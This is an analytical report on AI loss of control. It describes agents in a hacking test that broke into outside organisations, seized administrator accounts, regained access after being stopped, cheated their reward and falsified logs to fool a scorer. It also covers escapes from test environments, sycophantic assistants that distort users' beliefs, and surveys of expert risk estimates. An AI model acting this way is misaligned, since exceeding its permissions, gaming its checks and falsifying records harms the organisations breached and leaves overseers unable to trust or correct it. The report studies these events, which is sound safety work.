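A drive to survive explains little of this behaviour. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs or ruin their own scores, because the results might help others. An agent that cared only about its own task would not have agreed either. OpenAI thinks the behaviour came from training that rewarded models for working together through an official tool. The usual argument about instrumental convergence assumes one agent protecting one goal, so it gave no reason to expect agents to sacrifice their own scores for others.

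The investigation did not determine how much further the agents would have gone. According to The Decoder, METR thought a full inquiry should examine whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

### Cases at other organisations

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests of hacking ability (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September.

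TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a threat hunter at the security firm Forescout, compares the incidents at the two companies. In some, models broke through the barriers around them. In others, people had told the models that they were in a simulation, but configuration errors had left a route to the internet open. A model that attacks a real company while believing what it was told about the simulation has not knowingly gone past a limit, so these cases are weaker evidence that agents override people than the Hugging Face attack is.

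AISI's tests on the live internet are more useful for judging frequency, because AISI reported the number of runs. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026), the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because two companies' models were involved, a peculiarity of OpenAI's training is unlikely to explain all of these actions. The 8% rate applies only to hacking tests, in which people had asked the agents to attack something.

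The Australian case, which concerned a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, is much harder to assess. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites Australian government websites in a lawsuit he filed against OpenAI on 16 November, but the citation does not establish what an agent had been asked to do, what it accessed or whether it had any indication that the site was off limits.

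Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. No court has tested these claims, and IBTimes UK points out that the 80 were not all successful attacks. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported in September that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, a figure so much larger that it probably measures something very different.

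Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that an AI hacking tool called ARTEX left an independent security researcher's test environment and took customer data from WorkOS, an American technology company. The data included names, telephone numbers and parts of sales conversations. The first confirmed access was on 25 October, but WorkOS noticed only on 30 October, after the mass download had finished. The researcher came forward, said it was an accident and reported deleting the data. WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed that the tool was responsible. Nobody has published an explanation of how ARTEX got out, so the case adds little to what we know about motive.

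People can also blame AI for failures it did not cause. When Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase had technical failures in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators attributed the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

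### Overreaching agents or careless people

The Hugging Face attack can be read as what the theory of indifferent machines predicts. The agents had a narrow goal, met an obstacle and collected whatever might help, including credentials, internet access and control of other computers. They continued even when they recognised that nobody had authorised their actions.

OpenAI's review of its own training supports this reading. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded. OpenAI found that such cheating, and attempts to probe forbidden systems, became more common over training runs that contributed to the research model. Critics such as Thorstad have asked for evidence about the goals that real training produces, and these records provide some. They show that training can reward agents for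 disregarding limits, but not that it gives them a lasting wish for power.

The agents were also less competent than the machines in the theory. They could break into a company, but they misunderstood the test they were trying to pass, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer. Much of the harm came from a mistake that they were skilful enough to act on, so the case does not fit neatly into Hawking's contrast between malice and competence.

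On the other reading, the failure was human and fairly ordinary. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and set impossible tasks by accident, and it missed several earlier chances to notice the danger.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another notes during training and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package store | On-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
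| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI followed up an alert, stopped the test and made the connection with Hugging Face |

The agents also used a workspace belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, in the attack. Willison quotes a Modal executive who said that the customer had let anyone on the internet run code there.

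These mistakes explain why the agents succeeded and had so much time, but not why they tried. If the agents had respected their instructions, there would have been no attack, even with a badly protected test. A more careful company with the same agents might still have had a series of failed attempts. The two readings conflict only if one is treated as the whole explanation. The agents' disposition was itself partly a human mistake, since OpenAI's training had rewarded it.

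The readings suggest different remedies. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its commercial products, and their tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. This favours the view that ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the trouble. But the original instructions had already told the agents which method to use, and the agents went to great lengths to get round them. Developers who rely on instructions therefore need to know in advance which wording works.

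Even if the failure was ordinary, it is still some cause for concern, because the people who run future systems will make ordinary mistakes too, and those systems may be better at exploiting them.

### How far the episodes were from permanent loss of control

OpenAI lost control of its agents for days under the broad definition of loss of control, but it was not close to losing control under the much narrower definition in the International AI Safety Report, because Hugging Face could revoke the stolen credentials and OpenAI could stop the test. An irreversible loss would have required much more, such as agents running on computers that nobody could switch off, or people depending on the agents so heavily that nobody would risk switching them off.

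The recovery was partly due to luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that an outside process shut them down. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. A week later, OpenAI realised that its agents might be responsible. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach.

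Stopping the agents also did not undo everything they had done. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

Agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, which is the most worrying detail for future oversight. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. However, Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The entries they noticed were small and obvious tests, and the agents nearly always aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But the ability to falsify records could make a later incident harder to detect or reconstruct.

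On 25 July, OpenAI responded by stopping all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. In August it announced it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. On 20 September, an agent in another training run escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. Bonta alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours. Later that month, OpenAI said it was pausing all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, until it was confident it had better safeguards.

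## What studies of everyday use show about people ceding decisions

The agents that attacked Hugging Face went past limits that people had set. In everyday use, people more often hand over decisions voluntarily, because they want help with them. For example, someone might ask a chatbot whether to end a relationship and then do what it recommends.

### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could leave someone situationally disempowered. A person is situationally disempowered, in their definition, if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

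The researchers give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might press them into ranking economic needs above wildlife when they would normally do the opposite. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position to officials, even though they still know the facts and care about the forest.

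The definition is about how people handle a situation, not how many options they have in it. A prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values counts as empowered. A society could therefore score well on this measure even if its members lost most of their influence over the future.

Transcripts seldom show what a person values or does afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. A doctor, for example, could disempower any patient, because the doctor controls prescriptions and explains the illness. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on how the doctor behaves.

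A Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales.

| What the conversation could distort | What counted as severe | Most common form in moderate and severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms delusions or supplies invented information | Flattering agreement with what the user already thinks |
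| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the assistant | Verdicts on other people's character |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Complete scripts, such as messages to a partner |

Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations that should have reached the second model.

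Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings on each of the other two scales were rarer, but occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues tracked vulnerability, which is not itself disempowerment, because people in distress may be easier to influence. Conversations with more vulnerable users did get worse ratings.

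If a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day had the same rate as Claude (0.076%), about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ considerably between companies because their assistants and users differ.

The rate also depends heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of all use, it was below 1%. The overall rate is therefore low partly because so many people use Claude to write code. An assistant used mainly to discuss relationships could have a much higher rate even if it behaved the same way.

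### From potential harm to actual harm

Sharma and colleagues found signs in about 720 of 1.5 million conversations (0.048%) that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in about 270 (0.018%) that the user had acted against their own values. Some users said they had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". Others said they had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most of them kept those beliefs.

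Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. But these cases don't show how much of the harm Claude caused. People also regret messages they wrote to former partners without help, and a person who asks whether the neighbours are spying on them already suspects it. To measure Claude's effect, researchers would need to compare these users with similar people who asked a friend or no one.

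The users in these conversations usually asked for what Claude gave them, whereas researchers in the persuasion experiments had told AI systems to change people's minds. Users asked Claude to confirm a belief, it did, and they built on the answer. People who wanted a moral verdict or a script also tended to accept what they got, and few pushed back.

### Why the rate rose, and why users approved

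Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share rated as having moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

A shift towards personal subjects explains at most part of the rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. The timing fits the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but the rise took several months, and a change caused only by new models should have been immediate. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The rise may also reflect only a change in who rates conversations. As models improve, fewer people complain about plain mistakes, so personal conversations make up more of the remaining ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not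 separate these explanations.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential on each of the three scales, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They did so much less often than average when they had acted against their values, presumably because many of them had noticed. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

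Training assistants to earn approval could reward the behaviour that worries Sharma and colleagues. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program developers use in training to score replies by predicting which ones people will prefer. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the one the model scored highest. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. The incentive therefore looks weaker than the thumbs-up figures suggest, but the preference model didn't discourage the behaviour either.

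All of this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which supplied the conversations and the models that rated them and employed two of the four researchers. Outsiders can't inspect the transcripts, for good privacy reasons. Anthropic has an interest in low rates, but the two outside researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they already thought the subject serious. The team published its rating instructions, and another company could use them to check its own assistant in the same way.

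### Whether assistants leave decisions to their users

Independent researchers can't read private conversations, but they can send every assistant the same made-up requests. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) chose six behaviours they think support human agency and, in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models on them with 500 requests per behaviour.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
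|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | Asks the assistant to decide, say, whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 33.5% |
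| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes that the assistant become a partner or a financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the requests, and its o3 model graded the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost points for each fault. For example, a simulated student asked for help understanding a statistical result without being given a direct explanation. A reply that asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment kept all ten points. Another just explained the result, and it scored zero because its faults were worth 18 points.

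Anthropic's models did best overall. They averaged 59.5% for leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. But they did worst at respecting unusual values, scoring 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Both results may come from a readiness to question the user. An assistant that does this will resist making a rash decision for them, but it may also argue with a harmless preference.

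Newer models were not reliably better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, while its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. The rise that Sharma and colleagues observed coincided with Claude 4's release. The two findings may be linked, but agreeing to be someone's companion differs from distorting their beliefs, and developers have since replaced all these models.

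A low score is not always bad for the user. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that an experienced user may know a request is vague and want the assistant's best guess rather than questions. They therefore ask developers not to treat the scores as targets. The test requests were artificial and covered a single exchange, so the results can't show how an assistant behaves after months with the same person.

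The researchers also had 468 people mark some of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, o3 scored 0.58 against the average human mark, while individual people scored only 0.32 against the average of the others. o3's marks were closer to the average opinion than a typical person's were, but people don't agree much on what supports agency.

### How control can slip without deception

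An assistant that gave only good advice could still weaken a person's control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes a driver who starts asking an AI system for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows every turn and could not work out the route alone, even though the system has told no lies and the driver's goals have not changed.

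Oberman turns this into a mathematical model of an adviser that can only talk. The person's reliance changes after each message as follows:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here ε (epsilon) is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, η (eta) is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade, ε rises from 0 to 10% after one message, 19% after two, and about 65% after ten.

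The adviser's only goal is approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds dependence. Suppose the second kind earns 0.1 units less approval in that round and raises reliance from 0 to 0.01. People who already defer tend to question answers less, so Oberman assumes that reliance earns extra approval in every later round, here 0.01 units. The adviser also values each round 5% less than the one before. Over 15 rounds, the extra approval is worth about 0.097 units, less than the 0.1 lost, so the adviser does best by giving the most helpful answer. Over 16 rounds, it is worth about 0.102 units, so the adviser does better by building dependence.

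Oberman's result does not rely on a random draw of goals, as the theorems on power-seeking did, but needs only one goal, which is close to one that developers use.

A person may lose some control even to a well-meaning adviser. Suppose that ε has reached 0.4, so the person follows the adviser 40% of the time, and that the adviser always recommends what they would have done anyway. Their life goes just as they would like. But if the adviser began to give bad advice, they would follow it just as often, so they can guarantee themselves only 60% of what they could once secure alone. Whether this is already a loss of control depends on whether control means getting what one wants or, as Oberman holds, being able to get it whatever the adviser does.

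His model leaves out two things that protect people in practice. In the model, reliance depends only on the messages, not on how the advice turns out, whereas a real driver who keeps ending up in the wrong town will start checking again. The person in the model also never uses advice to make a different plan. A real driver who hears an unexpected instruction might guess there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The model therefore best suits advice that is nearly always good, or whose faults are hard to see. Nobody has measured η for a real assistant.

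Testing an adviser once, before release, would not help, because reliance grows afterwards. A fixed limit on reliance would cap how much of the guarantee the person could lose, and erasing the adviser's influence every 15 rounds would remove its reason to build that influence, at least with these numbers. Both safeguards would also take away some useful help, and neither would undo decisions the person had already made. Erasing influence works only because the adviser loses some approval at first when it builds dependence. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that it may lose none, in which case building dependence would be worthwhile even in a short relationship.

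### Doctors before and after AI

Some of the best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can point out possible growths as the doctor works. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience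 can't explain the fall.

A before-and-after comparison has no control group, so something else may have changed at the same time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, mentions the season, the mix of patients and trends over time as possibilities. The Hospitalist reports that the fall was larger in centres that started with higher rates. This surprised the researchers, but we would expect it if some centres had, by chance, had an unusually good three months beforehand.

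A newer trial did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
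| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

This makes a large, general loss of skill less likely, but it does not refute the Polish result. The Norwegian figures are uncertain enough to allow for a fall of about five points among experienced doctors. Those doctors also gained nothing measurable from the software while they used it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones that out-of-practice doctors miss. Training with AI might even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection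 in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who had learned with it got better results in examinations they later performed, though the study covered only six doctors.

Patients may benefit from AI even if doctors' loss of skill is real. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it. Suppose a hospital gained those 12.5 points whenever the software was on and lost the 6 points from the Polish study whenever it was off. It would find adenomas in more patients than before it adopted the software if it used the software in more than about a third of examinations.

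### When losing a skill means losing control

Sharma and colleagues also discuss navigation, but to show that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. People who forget how to steer by the stars can still go where they want if they have satellite navigation. The researchers think a lost skill matters if people needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what they care about or to act on it.

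Oberman's driver can also still choose the destination, so the two accounts disagree about whether it matters that the driver has no fallback. That seems to depend on how likely the help is to fail or change, and on whether the person would notice. A driver who arrives in the wrong town knows something went wrong, but a doctor who misses an adenoma usually gets no sign of the mistake. A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas is also worse at spotting the ones the software misses.

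Even if the Polish doctors did lose skill, they kept their aims and their authority over their patients' care. But their hospitals may then be less free to drop the software, because doing so would harm patients, and the supplier could take advantage of that to raise its price.

### Good reasons to defer

People have always let others decide things for them. Most patients, for example, would be worse off if they worked out their own treatment instead of following their doctor's advice. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not in itself a problem or a sign of disempowerment. They add that when someone is in acute danger, an assistant should put their immediate safety before their independence.

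AI also gives people abilities they did not have. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with it. A person who struggles to write can use an assistant to say what they mean, which makes their actions fit their values better. Assistants can correct false beliefs as well as confirm them. Sturgeon and colleagues cite research in which conversations with a language model substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

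Sharma and colleagues did not count conversations in which people gained control, so their figures show how often something may have gone wrong but not whether people gain or lose control on balance. Claude could be disempowering one user in 1,300 and helping hundreds of the others to run their own lives, though this remains to be shown. They cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to people's psychological health or wellbeing.

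The balance for individuals also can't be added up into a result for society. Sharma and colleagues accept that the gradual disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen with or without the kind they measured, but they suggest one way the two might be linked. If people who let AI distort their judgment also get more work done, they could outcompete people who work alone, and more of the economy's work would reflect values that nobody holds. To test this, researchers would have to follow people and firms over time and compare their decisions with those of similar people and firms that used AI less.

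## What experts and the public believe, and whether the fear misleads them

Nobody has yet followed people and firms for long enough to find out whether society is losing influence to AI. In the meantime, both sides of the public argument quote surveys of what people believe. These surveys can show how many researchers take the danger seriously and what they fear most, but the researchers in a field can all be wrong about its future.

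### How AI researchers answer

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so respondents did not know about the Hugging Face attack or most of the laboratory tests. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

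The best-known question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and some very high answers raised the mean to 18.3%. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and another quarter were 25% or higher, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

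The question covers much more than AI systems that are indifferent to people. Someone who expects a dictator to use AI to seize permanent power could answer 60% without expecting any system to disobey. So could someone who thinks people will live comfortably but without influence.

Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, in which some researchers were asked about catastrophe caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the general version, even though the general version also covers other catastrophes. IFLScience reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents in that round gave a figure above 10%, depending on the question.

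The survey's dates are even more sensitive to the wording of the question. In the latest round, researchers put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio says AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same question from people who attended a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who choose to attend an event about a danger probably take it more seriously than most.

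A milder form of this bias could affect the AI Impacts survey, because nine in ten of the invited researchers did not reply. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up about 34% of all those invited. If they were half as likely, they would make up about 68%.

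Nobody knows the direction of the bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. AI Impacts thinks its sample includes too few staff of the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. Good methods can reduce but not remove the uncertainty about people who never answered.

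In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for a probability of extinction. They say this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked researchers to say in their own words which one thing about AI worried them most.

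Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk, and another 4% were about keeping AI under control or in line with human values, so at most about 7% named the dangers closest to loss of control. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. The final sample of 4,260 people was larger than the AI Impacts sample, but the response rate was no better. The published rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, including more than 2,000 people who did not finish it.

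These results don't contradict those of AI Impacts. Researchers can think a catastrophe unlikely and worry more about other harms, yet still want precautions against it. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers thought the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", but we can learn little about people's other worries from their greatest one.

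### Ratings of lost agency

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about each danger separately. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

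The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. The experts gave one set of ratings assuming the world carries on as it is, and another assuming governments and organisations take practical, affordable precautions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if nothing changes | Chance with practical precautions |
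|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | More than 5% | Between 5% and 10% |

The last row follows from two general results. With precautions, every risk stayed at 5% or more, and only five risks stayed above 10%, none of which was loss of agency. The experts' rating for loss of agency with precautions was therefore at most about four points below their rating for conflicting goals, so they did not regard loss of agency as negligible.

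The method may even understate concern about lost agency. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts could probably picture a catastrophe more easily for weapons than for a gradual social change. A five-year limit is also more likely to capture a cyberattack than a slow handover of control. The experts ranked overreliance on AI, which is closely related to lost agency, 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when they chose the three risks that worried them most.

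These ratings are very different from estimates of the chance that people will permanently lose control. A loss of $100 billion is only a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, which itself fell far short of the end of human control. The panel may also have been unusually worried, since some members volunteered and all rated their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues say the percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

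An older survey, *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), asked more directly about control over decisions. The Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technology experts whether designers would let people easily control most technology-aided decisions in their lives by 2035, and 56% said no. The experts were not a random sample, and they answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In Elon University's follow-up, *Being Human in 2035* (2025), more of the roughly 300 experts expected people's sense of agency to get worse than to get better. Neither survey was about machines taking over, and technology can also take decisions away from its users because a company wants it to.

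### What the public expects

The public sounds more frightened than the researchers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025. In it, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought the same about AI destroying humanity.

That 53% isn't comparable with the researchers' median of 10%, because the poll asked people to choose a phrase, and someone who thinks the chance is 10% might well call that "somewhat likely". These views don't seem to have changed people's behaviour much. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

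Most people have more ordinary worries about AI. APN's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* reports a Pew survey in 37 countries. In most of them, more people were concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and in all but one, more people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them. South Koreans were among the most pessimistic about jobs, with 76% expecting losses, yet more of them were excited than concerned about AI in daily life. Pollsters evidently need to ask about particular effects as well as about AI in general.

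### What a stated probability is worth

Several prominent researchers gave warnings about AI in the autumn of 2026. Paul Christiano, who in 2019 had described a slow loss of control, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research behind today's AI, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, among others.

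Others gave numerical estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger's, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), attracted the most attention. SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports Neel Nanda's estimate, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Geoffrey Irving's and Marcus Williams's.

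| Person | Stated probability of human extinction | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Reportedly 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

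Some of these people are answering different questions. Williams's figure is for a world without new regulation, so he could consistently give a much lower one for the world he expects. Lists of such numbers often leave out these conditions. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives Christiano's figure as 46%. In the 2023 post that figure comes from, 46% was his probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His probability of an AI takeover was 22%.

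The same list and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) both drew on Wikipedia, but the list puts Hinton at 10–20% and the paper puts him at 50%. The list's estimates range from below 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, who doubts that machines would want to dominate, to 99.9%.

If it rains on about 30 of the 100 days for which a weather forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, those forecasts were well calibrated. Nobody can check forecasts about the end of human control this way, because it would happen at most once. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe in the next decade a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The first is giving a safe decade a 90% chance and the second 99%, so a safe decade would hardly show who judged better.

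*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The answers were about 10%, close to the human median in the latest survey. The models probably reflect what people have written on the subject, so their agreement gives no new evidence about the danger. Human experts can do better by examining the evidence, but their estimates alone don't show whether they have.

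A stated probability is still a useful summary of someone's judgment. A researcher who says 10% rejects both the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain and the claim that it's too unlikely to plan for. We have to look at the researcher's reasons to find out whether the estimate is right.

### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Some critics object more to the discussion of AI catastrophe than to the estimates of its likelihood. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024) that the pursuit of human-level AI, and the language of safety around it, lets developers avoid answering for harm they already do to marginalised groups. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna likewise urged people in 2023 to focus on AI's real harms instead of the end of humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* lists discrimination, lost privacy and violations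 of labour rights among the problems that critics think get less attention because of speculative fears.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a prediction of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their plans in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias, or the benefits of AI, then rated how much various risks concerned them. If frightening headlines distract people, those who read about catastrophe should have cared less about present harms.

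The headlines about catastrophe raised participants' concern about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which worried them much more throughout. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come "at the expense of alertness to present problems".

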